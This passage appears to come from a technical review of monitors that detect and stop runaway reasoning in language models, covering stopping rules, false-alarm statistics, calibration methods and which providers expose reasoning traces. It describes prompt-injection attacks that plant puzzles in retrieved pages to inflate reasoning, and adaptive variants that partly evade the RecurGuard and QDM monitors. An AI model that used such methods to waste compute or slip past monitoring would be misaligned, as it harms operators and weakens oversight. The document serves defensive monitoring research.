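Wang and colleagues propose training a small model to imitate their monitor. PUMA, the early-exit method from *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, already uses a narrower version of this idea. GPT-5-mini labelled steps in reasoning traces as redundant or new, producing 40,844 examples. GPT-4o-mini supplied more examples by rewriting new steps so that they stayed on topic but made no progress. The researchers then trained an embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters on these examples.

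The large models run only during training, while the small one runs on every request. The small model should help with excessive reflection, since its training examples include repetition in different words. PUMA also checks the answer before it stops generation, which offers some protection against the small model's mistakes. But redundancy is only one of the faults Wang and colleagues list, and reasoning about a planted puzzle would not count as redundant if it kept producing new steps.

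A small guard that generates text can still be too slow to run after every paragraph. *StepGuard* (2026) trained such a guard to check the actions of agents. Each check took 0.6 seconds and generated 195.5 tokens, which added only 7% to the total time because an agent's task needed about four checks. For 1,000 paragraphs of reasoning, the same guard would need ten minutes of computation and generate six times as much text as the trace contains.

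*TRACES* (2026) labels each reasoning step by type and uses the labels to decide when to stop. Checking after every step slowed token generation by roughly 10% to 30% on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The runs still finished sooner because they were shorter, and at one setting the average time on MATH-500 fell by 72%. This saving depends on stopping many traces early. A monitor that stops only rare runaways slows nearly every request but shortens few of them.

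## Combining signals into a stopping rule, and where the rule fails

A monitor that tracks several signals needs a rule for when to stop generation. It can stop when all the signals are abnormal, when any one of them is, or when a combined score passes a threshold. The designer also has to choose how long the abnormal readings must last before the monitor stops generation.

### All signals, any signal, or a combined score

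Suppose a monitor has three signals, each abnormal in 90% of runaway chunks and 10% of ordinary ones. If the signals vary independently, the rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Runaway chunks flagged | Ordinary chunks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any one signal abnormal | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| At least two abnormal | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three abnormal | 72.9% | 0.1% |

Requiring all the signals to fire removes fewer false alarms than it would if they were independent, because real signals overlap. Aziz and Kibria measured false alarm rates of 4.7% for recurrence and 5.3% for volume growth. If those false alarms had been independent, requiring both signals would have cut the rate to about 0.25%, but it only fell to 4.0%. A passage that resembles earlier text also adds little spread to the embeddings, so both signals tend to fire on the same passages.

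A rule that requires all signals also catches fewer kinds of runaway. If one of the signals is progress toward the question, the rule will miss most verbatim loops on the user's own problem, however high the recurrence rate climbs. A monitor meant to catch both loops and diversion therefore needs to stop when any one of several conditions is met, for example when the text ends in several identical copies, when a diversion rule is triggered, or when the trace reaches a cap. The false positive rate of this combination is at most the sum of the individual rates, so three rules with rates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.1% would together stop at most 0.5% of ordinary traces.

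With a combined score, strong evidence from one signal can make up for weak evidence from another. Suppose a chunk is far off topic and almost identical to an earlier chunk, but only four of the last 20 chunks resemble it, when the recurrence threshold requires five. A rule that requires every signal to meet its threshold ignores the chunk, but a combined score could still flag it. The classifier in RADAR, the attention-based monitor by Zhang and colleagues, combines its measures this way. However, fitting such a score requires examples of runaways, and the score may work poorly on kinds of runaways that the examples don't include. Aziz and Kibria avoid this problem by choosing their thresholds from ordinary traces only.

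### How long the readings must stay abnormal

Aziz and Kibria give a simple argument for requiring several abnormal chunks in a row. If an ordinary chunk meets the alarm condition with a probability of at most p, the chance that S particular chunks in a row all meet it is at most

η × p^S,

where η is 1 if the chunks are independent and larger if they are not. With p = 5%, S = 3 and independent chunks, this is 0.0125%. An ordinary trace of 100 chunks would then have about a 1.2% chance of a false alarm, compared with 99.4% if a single abnormal chunk were enough.

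But η can be large, because whatever makes one chunk look abnormal often affects the next one too. Suppose that 5% of ordinary chunks are abnormal overall, but half of those that follow an abnormal chunk are also abnormal. The chance that three particular consecutive chunks are all abnormal is then 5% × 50% × 50% = 1.25%, so η is 100, and about 46% of ordinary 100-chunk traces would set off the alarm. Aziz and Kibria present the bound as an explanation of why persistence helps, not as a prediction of the false positive rate.

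Requiring three abnormal chunks in a row also delays the alarm when the evidence is intermittent, because one normal chunk resets the count. If each chunk of a runaway is abnormal with probability q, independently of the others, the expected wait for three in a row is 1/q + 1/q² + 1/q³ chunks. That is 3.7 chunks when q is 90%, 14 when it is 50%, and 51 (about 4,400 tokens) when it is 30%. CUSUM, the running sum that Duan and colleagues use, handles intermittent evidence better because a normal chunk lowers the sum without necessarily resetting it to zero.

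Waiting to see whether a signal persists makes sense only for faults that last. A loop will still be there in the next chunk, but a calculation error may occupy a single step. The language-model monitor of Wang and colleagues stops at the first error it reports, so it can't use persistence to filter out false alarms.

### RecurGuard's rule

Aziz and Kibria's monitor, RecurGuard, counts a 64-word chunk as abnormal only if recurrence is above 0.20, volume growth is below 0.01 and progress is below −0.738. It skips the first two chunks and stops generation only after three abnormal chunks in a row, so the earliest possible stop is after chunk 5, at 320 words.

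The table shows an invented run on the train question, with a seating puzzle planted in the timetable.

| Chunk | Subject | Recurrence | Volume growth | Progress | Abnormal chunks in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Train | 0 | not used | 0.55 | 0 |
| 2 | Puzzle | 0 | not used | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | Puzzle | 0.50 | −0.21 | −0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | Train | 0 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 5 | Puzzle | 0.50 | −0.07 | −0.80 | 1 |
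| 6 | Puzzle | 0.60 | −0.07 | −0.85 | 2 |
| 7 | Puzzle | 0.67 | −0.05 | −0.85 | 3 (stop) |

The model's brief return to the train in chunk 4 resets the count. Without that return, RecurGuard would have stopped generation 128 words earlier, at the end of chunk 5 instead of chunk 7.

### Detection and savings under attack

The main detection tests used DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-7B model, reading-comprehension questions and one fixed set of thresholds. RecurGuard stopped 99 of 100 runs with a planted puzzle (the OverThink attack) and 46 of 50 runs with an encoded question (ExtendAttack). With samples of this size, the true detection rates could plausibly be as low as 95% for OverThink and 81% for ExtendAttack.

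The monitor cut token use by about 92% in each detected OverThink run. Attacked runs averaged 8,155 tokens, so a stopped run used about 650, which puts the typical alarm at around chunk 7 or 8. At these averages, 100 attacks would use about 73,000 tokens instead of 816,000, and the one missed run would account for 11% of the 73,000. The percentage saved also depends on the token budget. If the budget had been 32,000 tokens and the runs had used all of it, stopping after 650 would have saved 98%.

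Both of the length rules described earlier are much simpler than RecurGuard and caught more of these attacks, flagging every run of both. RecurGuard's advantage is therefore on ordinary tasks, especially programming, where it raised far fewer false alarms than length limits calibrated on short answers. A length limit calibrated on programming traffic would have been a stronger competitor, but Aziz and Kibria did not test one.

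Screening the input with Llama Guard 3, a small classifier for harmful content, was no substitute for either approach. It flagged none of 50 OverThink prompts.

### What each signal contributed

Aziz and Kibria also ran RecurGuard with some of its signals switched off. The detection rates below are for the 100 OverThink runs. The false positive rates correspond to 7, 8, 6 and 0 of the 150 ordinary question-answering runs they had set aside for testing.

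| Signals required | Detection rate (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | 100 | 4.7 |
| Volume growth | 100 | 5.3 |
| Recurrence and volume growth | 100 | 4.0 |
| Progress | 99 | 0 |
| Progress and recurrence | 99 | 0 |
| Progress and volume growth | 99 | 0 |
| All three | 99 | 0 |

In this test, requiring all three signals before stopping a run worked no better than using the progress signal alone. The progress signal would also stop every run that the full rule stops, so the extra conditions can only remove alarms. The progress signal had raised no false alarms to remove.

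The formulas also make the signals overlap early in a trace. A progress score below −0.738 means the chunk's highest similarity to an earlier chunk exceeds its similarity to the question by more than 0.738. Unless its similarity to the question is clearly negative, the chunk must then be more than 0.70 similar to at least one earlier chunk, which counts as recurrence. Chunk 5 has four predecessors, so one match gives a recurrence rate of 1/4 = 0.25, above the threshold of 0.20. Up to chunk 5, an abnormal progress score therefore practically guarantees an abnormal recurrence rate. The recurrence condition can make a difference only from chunk 6 on, and most ordinary runs in the test had ended by then.

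A better test would use long ordinary traces on which progress alone raises false alarms. For example, a proof might return at chunk 300 to a lemma from chunk 40, in algebra that looks nothing like the question. The progress score compares the new chunk with the whole trace, so it may fall below the threshold. Recurrence covers only the last 20 chunks, so it could stay at zero, and the full rule would then let the proof continue. If progress alone flagged 1% of such traces and the full rule flagged 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 would show about ten false alarms from progress alone and one from the full rule. The 150 short runs were too few to reveal a difference of that size, even if they had been long enough.

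Such a test should also let the designer recalibrate each version of the rule, because the main advantage of requiring several signals is that each threshold can be looser. For instance, a progress threshold of −0.60 might catch diversions that −0.738 misses, while the recurrence condition limits the additional false alarms. A fair test would compare the two versions' detection rates at the same false positive rate. It should also include spontaneous runaways, since all the runaways in the published test came from attacks.

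### Attackers who adapt to the monitor

Aziz and Kibria also tested attacks adapted to the monitor. One variant kept an 11.9-fold amplification, and about half its runs escaped both RecurGuard and the output check QDM. Another escaped every time but reached only 2.2-fold amplification.

In the more costly variant, RecurGuard alone caught 21% of the runs and QDM alone caught 38%. Together they caught about 50%, so only about 9% of the runs triggered both.

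Aziz and Kibria suggest that an attacker has to give up most of the amplification to escape the monitor completely. They observed this trade-off on one model, with 100 runs of each variant, but did not prove it in general. Their theorem rearranges the alarm condition for the progress score into a condition on similarities. That condition does not involve the number of tokens, so the theorem cannot rule out an attack that escapes the monitor and still generates many tokens.

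### Summarised and empty traces

All these results assume that the monitor can read the full trace. Kumar and colleagues, who devised OverThink, propose trace monitoring as a defence, but many customers of commercial models receive only a summary of the trace or none of it.

Aziz and Kibria tested RecurGuard on summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model answered the user in all 30 attacked runs but used 21.3 times the normal number of tokens. RecurGuard caught five of the 30. QDM caught all 30, but only after the model had generated the tokens. It flagged none of 30 ordinary runs.

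A summary weakens the rule in two ways. It can reduce twenty failed seating plans to one sentence saying that the model tried several arrangements, which removes the recurrence. It also delays the earliest possible alarm, because RecurGuard still needs 320 words, which cover about 4,300 tokens of reasoning if the summary is a tenth as long as the trace. Aziz and Kibria attribute the lost detections to limited visibility rather than poor calibration, but they kept the thresholds from full traces, so thresholds and chunk sizes chosen for summaries might recover some of those detections.

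Aziz and Kibria received empty reasoning blocks from Claude Opus 4.7, probably because of a default setting. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, this model omits the reasoning text unless the customer asks for a summary. RecurGuard could therefore have run on summaries, though probably with the same weakness it had on Sonnet.

RecurGuard returns "no alarm" for an empty trace, just as it does for a healthy one. An operator should record the two cases separately. Otherwise, if a provider stops returning traces by default, the monitor could stop working without anyone noticing.

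### Which providers return the reasoning

The next table shows what reasoning text customers could read in the second half of 2026. It draws on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google; SpaceXSI's *Reasoning* (for the Grok models); DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*; Moonshot AI's *use thinking models* (for the Kimi models); and the guide to the inference engine vLLM.

| Service | Reasoning text available to the customer |
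|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Summary; newer models omit it by default |
| Hosted GPT models (OpenAI) | Summary, on request |
| Gemini 2.5 and 3 (Google) | Summary, on request; can arrive in instalments during generation |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXSI) | Summary; can arrive during generation |
| DeepSeek V4 (DeepSeek) | Chain of thought; can arrive during generation |
| Kimi K2.6 and K3 (Moonshot AI) | Reasoning text; K2.6 can stream it before the answer |
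| Open-weight models on the operator's own servers (vLLM) | Full trace |

A customer can therefore run a rule like RecurGuard's on DeepSeek and Kimi models without hosting them. This is especially useful because customers may lack other ways to discourage loops. In DeepSeek's thinking mode, the temperature, presence penalty and frequency penalty settings have no effect, and Grok's reasoning models reject requests that include either penalty.

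The same company can follow different policies for different models. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how people who run its open-weight models can read the full trace, which OpenAI does not offer on its hosted models. It advises against showing the trace to end users, because the trace may contain harmful content or confidential instructions. A program can still check the full trace in the background while users see a summary.

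Some customers may be able to negotiate more access. Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models on its Bedrock service, tells customers who want the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to contact their account team. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer is unreliable, since Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models may refuse.

A customer who receives no reasoning text can still measure how long the model has run without visible output. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens per second, 8,000 tokens of hidden reasoning take 160 seconds, so a timeout can limit length. It is less precise than a token count because the speed varies with the load on the service.

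### What only the provider can monitor

The provider can read the full trace even when the customer sees only a summary. It can also count tokens as the model generates them and use the model's internal signals. By comparing requests from different customers, it could notice that the same web page keeps preceding extremely long traces. When an alarm goes off, the provider can insert the end-of-thinking token and get an answer from the existing reasoning, while a customer who cancels a request usually has to start again.

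Some providers already run a second model on the reasoning. Anthropic uses a different model to write its summaries, and OpenAI's summariser also blocks harmful content. A check for runaway generation could run at the same point. The financial incentive to add one is mixed, because a runaway takes up capacity but also brings in revenue. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI all charge for reasoning tokens that the customer cannot read.

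A customer's retrieval application often combines the user's question and several web pages into one prompt, and the provider may see only the combined text. If the provider used all of it as the anchor for the progress score, a puzzle planted in a web page would count as part of the task. The customer could prevent this by marking the user's question in the request, so that the provider can compare the full trace with the question alone.

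## False alarms on ordinary tasks

A monitor scores every request, and on most services nearly all requests are ordinary. Even a low false positive rate can therefore interrupt more users than runaway generation does.

### Results on four kinds of clean work

Aziz and Kibria ran six detectors on requests that nobody had tampered with, using DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-7B model. The requests were reading-comprehension questions, short programming problems (HumanEval), school word problems (GSM8K) and news articles to summarise. The table gives the percentage of runs each detector flagged. The "no answer" detector flags a run whose final answer has fewer than five tokens.

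| Detector | Questions (200 runs) | Code (100) | Mathematics (100) | Summaries (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, 99th percentile | 1 | 69 | 0 | 0 |
| Length, z-score | 1 | 80 | 0 | 1 |
| Compression ratio | 1 | 27 | 0 | 2 |
| No answer | 0.5 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Output drift (QDM) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 89 |
| RecurGuard | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

RecurGuard's advantage over the length rules comes almost entirely from the coding task. On the other three tasks, neither length rule flagged more than 1% of runs. QDM had a high false-alarm rate only on summaries.

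The 17 code runs without an answer may not have been ordinary. Nobody had attacked them, but a run with no usable answer has often exhausted its token budget, and Twist and colleagues found spontaneous overflow on programming tasks. If these runs were runaways, a detector was right to flag them, and RecurGuard missed at least 16. But the model may have put its code in the trace instead of the answer. The length rules did poorly in either case. Even if both flagged all 17, the two rules also flagged 52 (63%) and 63 (76%) of the other 83 runs.

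### How much a clean record proves

A monitor that raises no alarm on 150 runs could still have a false positive rate above zero. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates. For x false alarms in n runs, with p = x/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its upper limit is

[p + z²/2n + z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

When there are no false alarms, the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For the 150 questions that Aziz and Kibria held out from calibration, it is 3.84/153.84, or 2.5%. It is 3.7% for no false alarms in 100 runs and 5.4% for one in 100.

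Aziz and Kibria treat only the 150 questions as independent evidence, because 30 of the 100 runs on each of the other tasks were also in the calibration set. They had chosen thresholds that raised no alarm on that set, so the one false alarm on code must have come from the other 70 runs. The held-out rate for code is 1 in 70, or 1.4%, with an upper limit of 7.7%. For mathematics and summaries, it is 0 in 70 each, with an upper limit of 5.2%.

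Showing that a false-alarm rate is very low takes a lot of data. An operator would need about 3,840 ordinary traces without a single alarm to bring the upper limit on the rate down to 0.1%.

### Different calibration sets

The length limits came from short answers only, while RecurGuard's thresholds came from 50 reading questions and 30 examples from each of the other tasks. Part of the gap on code therefore comes from the choice of calibration data rather than the quality of the signals.

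Calibrating the length rules on the same 140 traces might not have made the comparison fair either. If 17% of code runs exhausted the budget, about five of the 30 code traces in the calibration set would have done so too, raising the 99th percentile to the full budget. A better test would remove failed runs from the calibration set and give each task its own limit.

Failed runs could also have made RecurGuard less sensitive. If some of its calibration traces were spontaneous runaways, the threshold search would have rejected the settings that caught them. This might be one reason the alarm level for progress is as low as −0.738.

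### Traces too short to trigger an alarm

RecurGuard cannot stop a trace before it reaches 320 words, or about 420 tokens. Ordinary question-answering runs averaged 357 tokens, including the answer, so many of the 150 held-out traces were probably too short to cause a false alarm at any threshold settings. This is inferred from the average, so a few runs could have been much longer.

The upper limit on the false-alarm rate depends on how many of the 150 traces were long enough to test the rule. As a rough estimate, if trace lengths follow a log-normal distribution with a mean of 357 tokens, at most 28% exceed 420 tokens, whatever the spread. That would leave at most about 43 long traces, and 0 false alarms in 43 gives an upper limit of 8.2%. There must be at least eight long traces, because the volume-growth signal alone raised eight false alarms on the same runs and needs just as many chunks.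 With only eight, the upper limit would be 32%.

The 2.5% limit is still valid for similar short questions, where short traces are a real part of the traffic, but it provides little evidence about long reasoning. The mathematics and summary runs don't fill this gap, since none exceeded the 99th percentile of the short-answer lengths, and only the code runs were often long.

### Hard mathematics, proofs and agents

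Aziz and Kibria did not test RecurGuard on competition mathematics, long proofs or agent work. The correct competition traces that Hosseini and colleagues collected from Qwen3-4B averaged 12,000 tokens, or about 143 chunks. A run of three abnormal chunks could end at any of 139 points in a trace of that length, compared with one point in a trace of five chunks.

False alarms could be even harder to avoid in agent work. Suppose a user asks an agent to "make the build pass". The agent edits a file, runs the tests, reads nearly the same error messages and tries again. Its notes on each attempt might have a similarity of 0.10 to the request and 0.95 to the notes on the previous attempt, giving a progress score of −0.85. Recurrence would be high and volume growth low, so the monitor would stop the agent after three such chunks in a row, even though it might need only one more edit to succeed.

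An operator can measure these errors before anyone loses work to them. The monitor first logs its alarms without stopping any traces, and people then read the flagged traces and count how many were ordinary. The log should also record the length of each trace, because a low false positive rate on short traces can hide a higher rate on long ones.

### When runaways are rare

Suppose that one request in 1,000 leads to runaway generation, and that a monitor detects 99% of runaways and has a false positive rate of 1%. Of 100,000 requests, 100 are runaways and the monitor stops 99 of them. It also stops 999 of the 99,900 ordinary requests. Only 99 of its 1,098 stops, or 9%, are correct. The language-model monitor of Wang and colleagues has a published false positive rate of 1.04%, so it would do about the same at this detection rate.

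The next table gives the percentage of stops that are correct at other rates, still assuming 99% detection.

| Share of requests that run away | False positive rate 0.1% | 1% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 9 | 4 |
| 1 in 100 | 91 | 50 | 29 |
| 1 in 5 | 99.6 | 96 | 91 |

The 2.5% column matters for RecurGuard because its test on 150 questions cannot rule out a false positive rate just below 2.5%. The same monitor could therefore be useful for agents that often run away but a nuisance on a general chat service. When runaways are rare, raising the detection rate hardly reduces the share of stops that are wrong. With one runaway in 1,000 requests and a false positive rate of 1%, 91% of stops would be wrong even if the monitor caught every runaway.

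### Alarms that come in clusters

As explained earlier, requiring three abnormal chunks in a row helps much less when abnormal chunks cluster, which matters on long traces even if few chunks are abnormal. If 2% of ordinary chunks are abnormal and chunks are independent, the rule wrongly stops about 0.16% of 200-chunk traces (198 possible starting points × 0.02³).

Now suppose that 2% of chunks are still abnormal overall, but an abnormal chunk is followed by another 60% of the time. A cluster then ends after 40% of abnormal chunks, so new clusters start at a rate of 2% × 40% = 0.8% per chunk. Of these clusters, 60% × 60% = 36% last for at least three chunks. Clusters long enough to trigger the rule therefore start at a rate of about 0.29% per chunk, and over 200 chunks the rule stops about 44% of ordinary traces. To bring the false alarm rate back to 0.16% or less, the rule would have to wait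 for 15 abnormal chunks in a row, or about 1,260 tokens.

Designers can avoid this problem by choosing the threshold from whole traces. They take the most suspicious score from each ordinary trace and set the threshold so that few of these scores exceed it. This accounts for any clustering within a trace. Both of the calibration methods described below with a finite-sample guarantee use this idea.

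### Counting expressions of doubt

In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to stop models from reasoning about questions that lack the information needed to answer them, such as "How long is the journey?" without a timetable. (This is a different team from the one behind *Word Salad Chopper*.) Zhang and colleagues also used such questions to provoke excessive reflection. For the early-stopping method, a false positive means stopping the model's reasoning on a question that does have an answer.

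The method counts phrases such as "cannot determine" and "missing information". To find such phrases, the researchers collected 800 pairs of traces from four models, with one trace in each pair for a complete word problem and the other for the same problem with its background removed. Classifiers identified 740 phrases that helped tell the two kinds of trace apart, and the researchers kept the 102 that clearly expressed missing information, impossibility or guesswork. They left out general phrases containing "maybe" or "wait", which are also common in healthy reasoning.

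Their first stopping rule models the phrases as a renewal process, a sequence of events separated by random gaps. The rule needs the mean gap μ and its standard deviation σ from ordinary traces. If N is the number of phrases in the first t tokens, the score is

Z = (N − t/μ) ÷ √(tσ²/μ³).

For example, let μ and σ both be 200 tokens. After 2,000 tokens, the expected count is 10 with a standard deviation of about 3.16, so 18 phrases give a Z of 2.53. The rule checks every 250 tokens, so it has made eight checks by then. To keep the total false positive rate at 5% over eight independent checks, each check can have a false positive rate of only 0.64%, which corresponds to a Z threshold of 2.49. The rule therefore needs at least 18 phrases to stop generation at this point.

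This calculation assumes that the gaps are independent and follow one distribution, that the trace is long enough for a normal approximation, and that the checks are independent. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning text breaks these assumptions. If expressions of doubt cluster, the count varies more than the formula allows and false stops become more common. The researchers also set the number of checks from the median length of the calibration traces, so about half of similar traces receive more checks than the correction covers.

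### A rule without a model of the gaps

The other rule, called Maxwise, makes no assumption about the gaps. Every 250 tokens, it divides the number of phrases so far by the number of tokens so far. Each ordinary calibration trace's score is its highest value. With n scores and a target false positive rate of α, the threshold is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

With 200 calibration traces and a target of 5%, k is 191, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. A new trace from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of at most 10/201, or just under 5%.

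This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new trace with any calibration trace would not change the probabilities. A 5% false-alarm target needs at least 19 calibration traces, and a 0.1% target needs at least 999. With fewer, the formula sets the threshold to infinity, so the rule never stops anything.

Dividing by the whole length makes the rule slow to detect a runaway that starts late. Suppose the threshold is 1 phrase per 100 tokens, and the first 10,000 tokens contain 20 phrases. If the model then produces 3 phrases per 100 tokens, the average passes the threshold only after another 4,000 tokens. A rule that used only a window of recent text would detect the runaway sooner, but the designer would have to recalculate the threshold for that window.

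### What happened when the questions changed

Xie and colleagues calibrated their rules on 200 GSM8K problems with a false-alarm target of 5%, then tested 12 open-weight models on other material. They calibrated a length limit the same way as Maxwise. Each cell below gives the percentage of answerable questions on which the rule stopped the model by mistake, then the percentage of unanswerable questions on which it stopped the model.

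| Test set | Length limit | Renewal | Maxwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC (similar word problems) | 4.5 / 32.2 | 3.8 / 69.8 | 5.4 / 70.9 |
| UMWP (easier arithmetic) | 0.6 / 8.6 | 2.9 / 46.8 | 5.5 / 48.7 |
| MiP (competition mathematics) | 20.7 / 61.5 | 1.1 / 71.2 | 3.2 / 73.4 |
| MMLU (school and college mathematics) | 12.9 / 39.9 | 0.8 / 66.4 | 2.6 / 75.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4 / 32.1 | 1.4 / 24.9 | 2.6 / 32.4 |
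| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no mathematics) | 23.7 / 10.9 | 4.8 / 24.6 | 6.0 / 31.3 |

The length limit met its false-alarm target on similar problems but exceeded it on harder ones. On the last two sets, it stopped a larger share of answerable questions than unanswerable ones, so it did worse than stopping traces at random. The phrase-based rules stayed close to the target, but the guarantee cannot explain this because the new questions were not exchangeable with the old ones. A more likely reason is that hard questions lengthen the reasoning without making the model write that information is missing.

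False-alarm rates also differ between models, which these averages don't show. Maxwise stopped MiMo-7B on 14% of answerable questions in UMWP, and DeepSeek's distilled 7B model on 14% of those in Humanity's Last Exam. The detection rates on the two science sets are probably underestimates, because removing the background does not always make a science question unanswerable. For example, a model can sometimes choose the right diagnostic test from the options alone.

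Signals from the model's hidden states did worse when the questions changed. Xie and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of four models to recognise unanswerable word problems. On held-out data of the same kind, the probes had an AUC of 0.989 or higher. On MiP and MMLU, with thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate, the probes stopped between 31% and 44% of answerable questions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a related finding that good ranking by a monitor called PrefixGuard did not always produce useful alarms at low false positive rates.

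None of these tests included verbatim loops or planted tasks. A seating puzzle would probably contain few of the 102 phrases, and a looping trace might contain none. However, the Maxwise calibration works with any score that a monitor computes as the trace grows. For instance, an operator could apply it to the recurrence rate by recording the highest level that each ordinary trace sustains for three chunks.

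### Conformal risk control

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calibration for a monitor that stops incorrect or harmful output. A separate verifier model scores each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a threshold λ. Raising λ catches more bad outputs but also stops more good ones.

Conformal risk control picks the highest λ for which

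n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where R is the share of n good calibration outputs that the monitor would stop, and ε is the permitted false positive rate. The extra 1/(n + 1) allows for the next output being a false alarm. With n = 200 and ε = 5%, the formula allows nine false alarms in the calibration set, because (9 + 1)/201 is just under 5%. This is the same number as under Maxwise, since a stop is either right or wrong and both methods count whole traces.

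The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but an operator has only one. With 200 traces and nine permitted false alarms, there is about a 45% chance that the chosen threshold's true false positive rate exceeds 5%. Schirmer and colleagues therefore also offer a stricter version, which keeps the rate below ε with a chosen confidence. At 95% confidence and an ε of 5%, their bound allows only three false alarms in 200 traces. For an ε of 0.1%, it requires at least 2,995 good traces with no false alarms.

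The researchers tested the monitor on solutions to competition mathematics problems by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of them, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. Both versions of the monitor kept the false positive rate within its limit. According to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, the monitor caught about 75% of Haiku's incorrect solutions and about 80% of Mistral's at a limit of 20%. If the false positive rate was exactly 20%, only about 29% of the Haiku solutions it stopped were incorrect, compared with 92% for Mistral. Haiku's share was lower under the same limit because it made far fewer mistakes.

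The guarantee also doesn't cover how much the monitor detects. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with Mistral's own token probabilities, detection at a false-alarm limit of 30% fell from above 90% to about 50%. An operator can instead use the method to limit missed detections, but that requires labelled examples of bad outputs and gives up the limit on false alarms. For runaways, those examples would have to represent future loops and diversions, including attacks nobody has tried yet.

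A more complex alternative, *E-valuator* (2025), estimates how much more likely a run's whole history of scores is in a failing run than in a successful one. It raises an alarm when this ratio exceeds 1/ε, which is 20 for a 5% limit. If the ratio were exact, at most 5% of successful runs would ever exceed 20, however long they lasted, but trained classifiers have to estimate it. Schirmer and colleagues found that this version exceeded its limit on Mistral's solutions at targets of 5% and 10%, and that the single threshold usually raised alarms earlier.

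### Keeping the guarantee when the task mix changes

Conformal risk control doesn't assume a particular distribution of scores, but it does require exchangeable calibration examples (*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, 2026). A change in the mix of tasks can violate this requirement even if the model and monitor stay the same.

Suppose 90% of a service's requests are questions and 10% are programming tasks. The monitor wrongly stops 0.2% of the questions and 8% of the programming tasks. Its overall false positive rate is 0.98%, which meets a limit of 1% and hides the much higher rate for programming tasks. If a new customer raises the share of programming tasks to half, the overall rate rises to 4.1%.

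Calibrating each task separately fixes both problems, provided the operator can tell the tasks apart and has enough traces of each. With a false-alarm limit of 0.1%, each of the four tasks would need at least 999 ordinary traces. If the operator can't identify the task, the monitor can apply whichever of the four thresholds flags the fewest traces to all requests. The limit then holds for any mix of those four tasks, but the monitor misses more runaways, and the limit still isn't guaranteed to hold for any other task.

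The ordinary traces must also contain no runaways. In the example with 200 traces and a 5% limit, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. If 20 unnoticed runaways had the highest scores, the threshold would fall in the middle of their scores, and the monitor would miss about half of all similar runaways.

A new model version, system prompt or effort level can change the traces as much as a new task can, so each requires a new calibration set. Between calibrations, an operator can monitor the share of requests that raise an alarm. A sudden rise could come from an attack or from a new kind of ordinary work, and someone has to read a sample of the stopped traces to find out which.

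## What happens after the monitor stops the reasoning

When an alarm ends the reasoning, the user is still waiting for an answer. The best next step depends on what went wrong and how likely it is that the alarm was false.

| Action | What the user receives | Further cost | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel and return an error | No answer | None, unless the user tries again | Runaways that a retry didn't fix |
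| Force an answer | An answer from the unfinished trace | The answer, plus any reasoning that continues inside it | Loops and excessive reflection after an answer has appeared |
| Retry with other sampling settings | Usually a full answer, later | A second run | Verbatim loops |
| Retry without untrusted input | An answer that may lack information | A second run | Diversion |
| Lower the priority | The full result, later | Up to the whole token budget | Uncertain alarms, such as possible excessive reflection |
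| Ask the user | A question and the work so far | The user's time | Long tasks |

### Starting again

A retry helps only if something changes, since at temperature zero the model would generate practically the same loop again. Random sampling may avoid a repeat if the loop was spontaneous. In a post on Google's developer forum titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a user describes a model that sometimes kept calling a tool for hours. One day's 83 calls to the model cost more than £400. The same prompt finished within seconds when it was run again a few minutes later.

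In Aziz and Kibria's tests on open-weight models, a planted puzzle made most runs fail, so retrying a diverted run with the same input would probably fail too. The retry has to leave out the retrieved text, or at least the page that the flagged chunks most resemble. In the train example, that page also contains the timetable, so the model could only reply that it doesn't know the times.

Retries need their own limit. If 20% of runs loop and retries are independent, 4% of requests still have no answer after one retry, and 0.8% after two. Some requests are far more likely than others to cause loops, so the real figures would be higher. According to Anthropic, the coding agent Claude Code limits retries for a related fault. When a response says a tool call will follow but doesn't contain one, Claude Code requests the call up to two more times and then ends the turn.

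### When a forced answer helps

Forcing an answer works best when the trace already contains one. The looping AIME trace that kept returning to 5694 had everything the model needed to answer. A diverted trace may contain nothing about the user's question, so a forced answer is at best about as good as one given without reasoning. That may be enough for the train question but not for a hard proof.

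The timing of the stop also matters. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) inserted a sentence stating a wrong answer at 90 points where DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model already had the right one. The model's final answer was right 32% of the time when it was forced to answer immediately afterwards, and 94% of the time when it continued reasoning.

A monitor that stops the reasoning at the first faulty step, as the Reasoning Safety Monitor does, would force the model to answer right after an error. Removing the faulty step first might prevent some of the damage, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

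### Reasoning that continues in the answer

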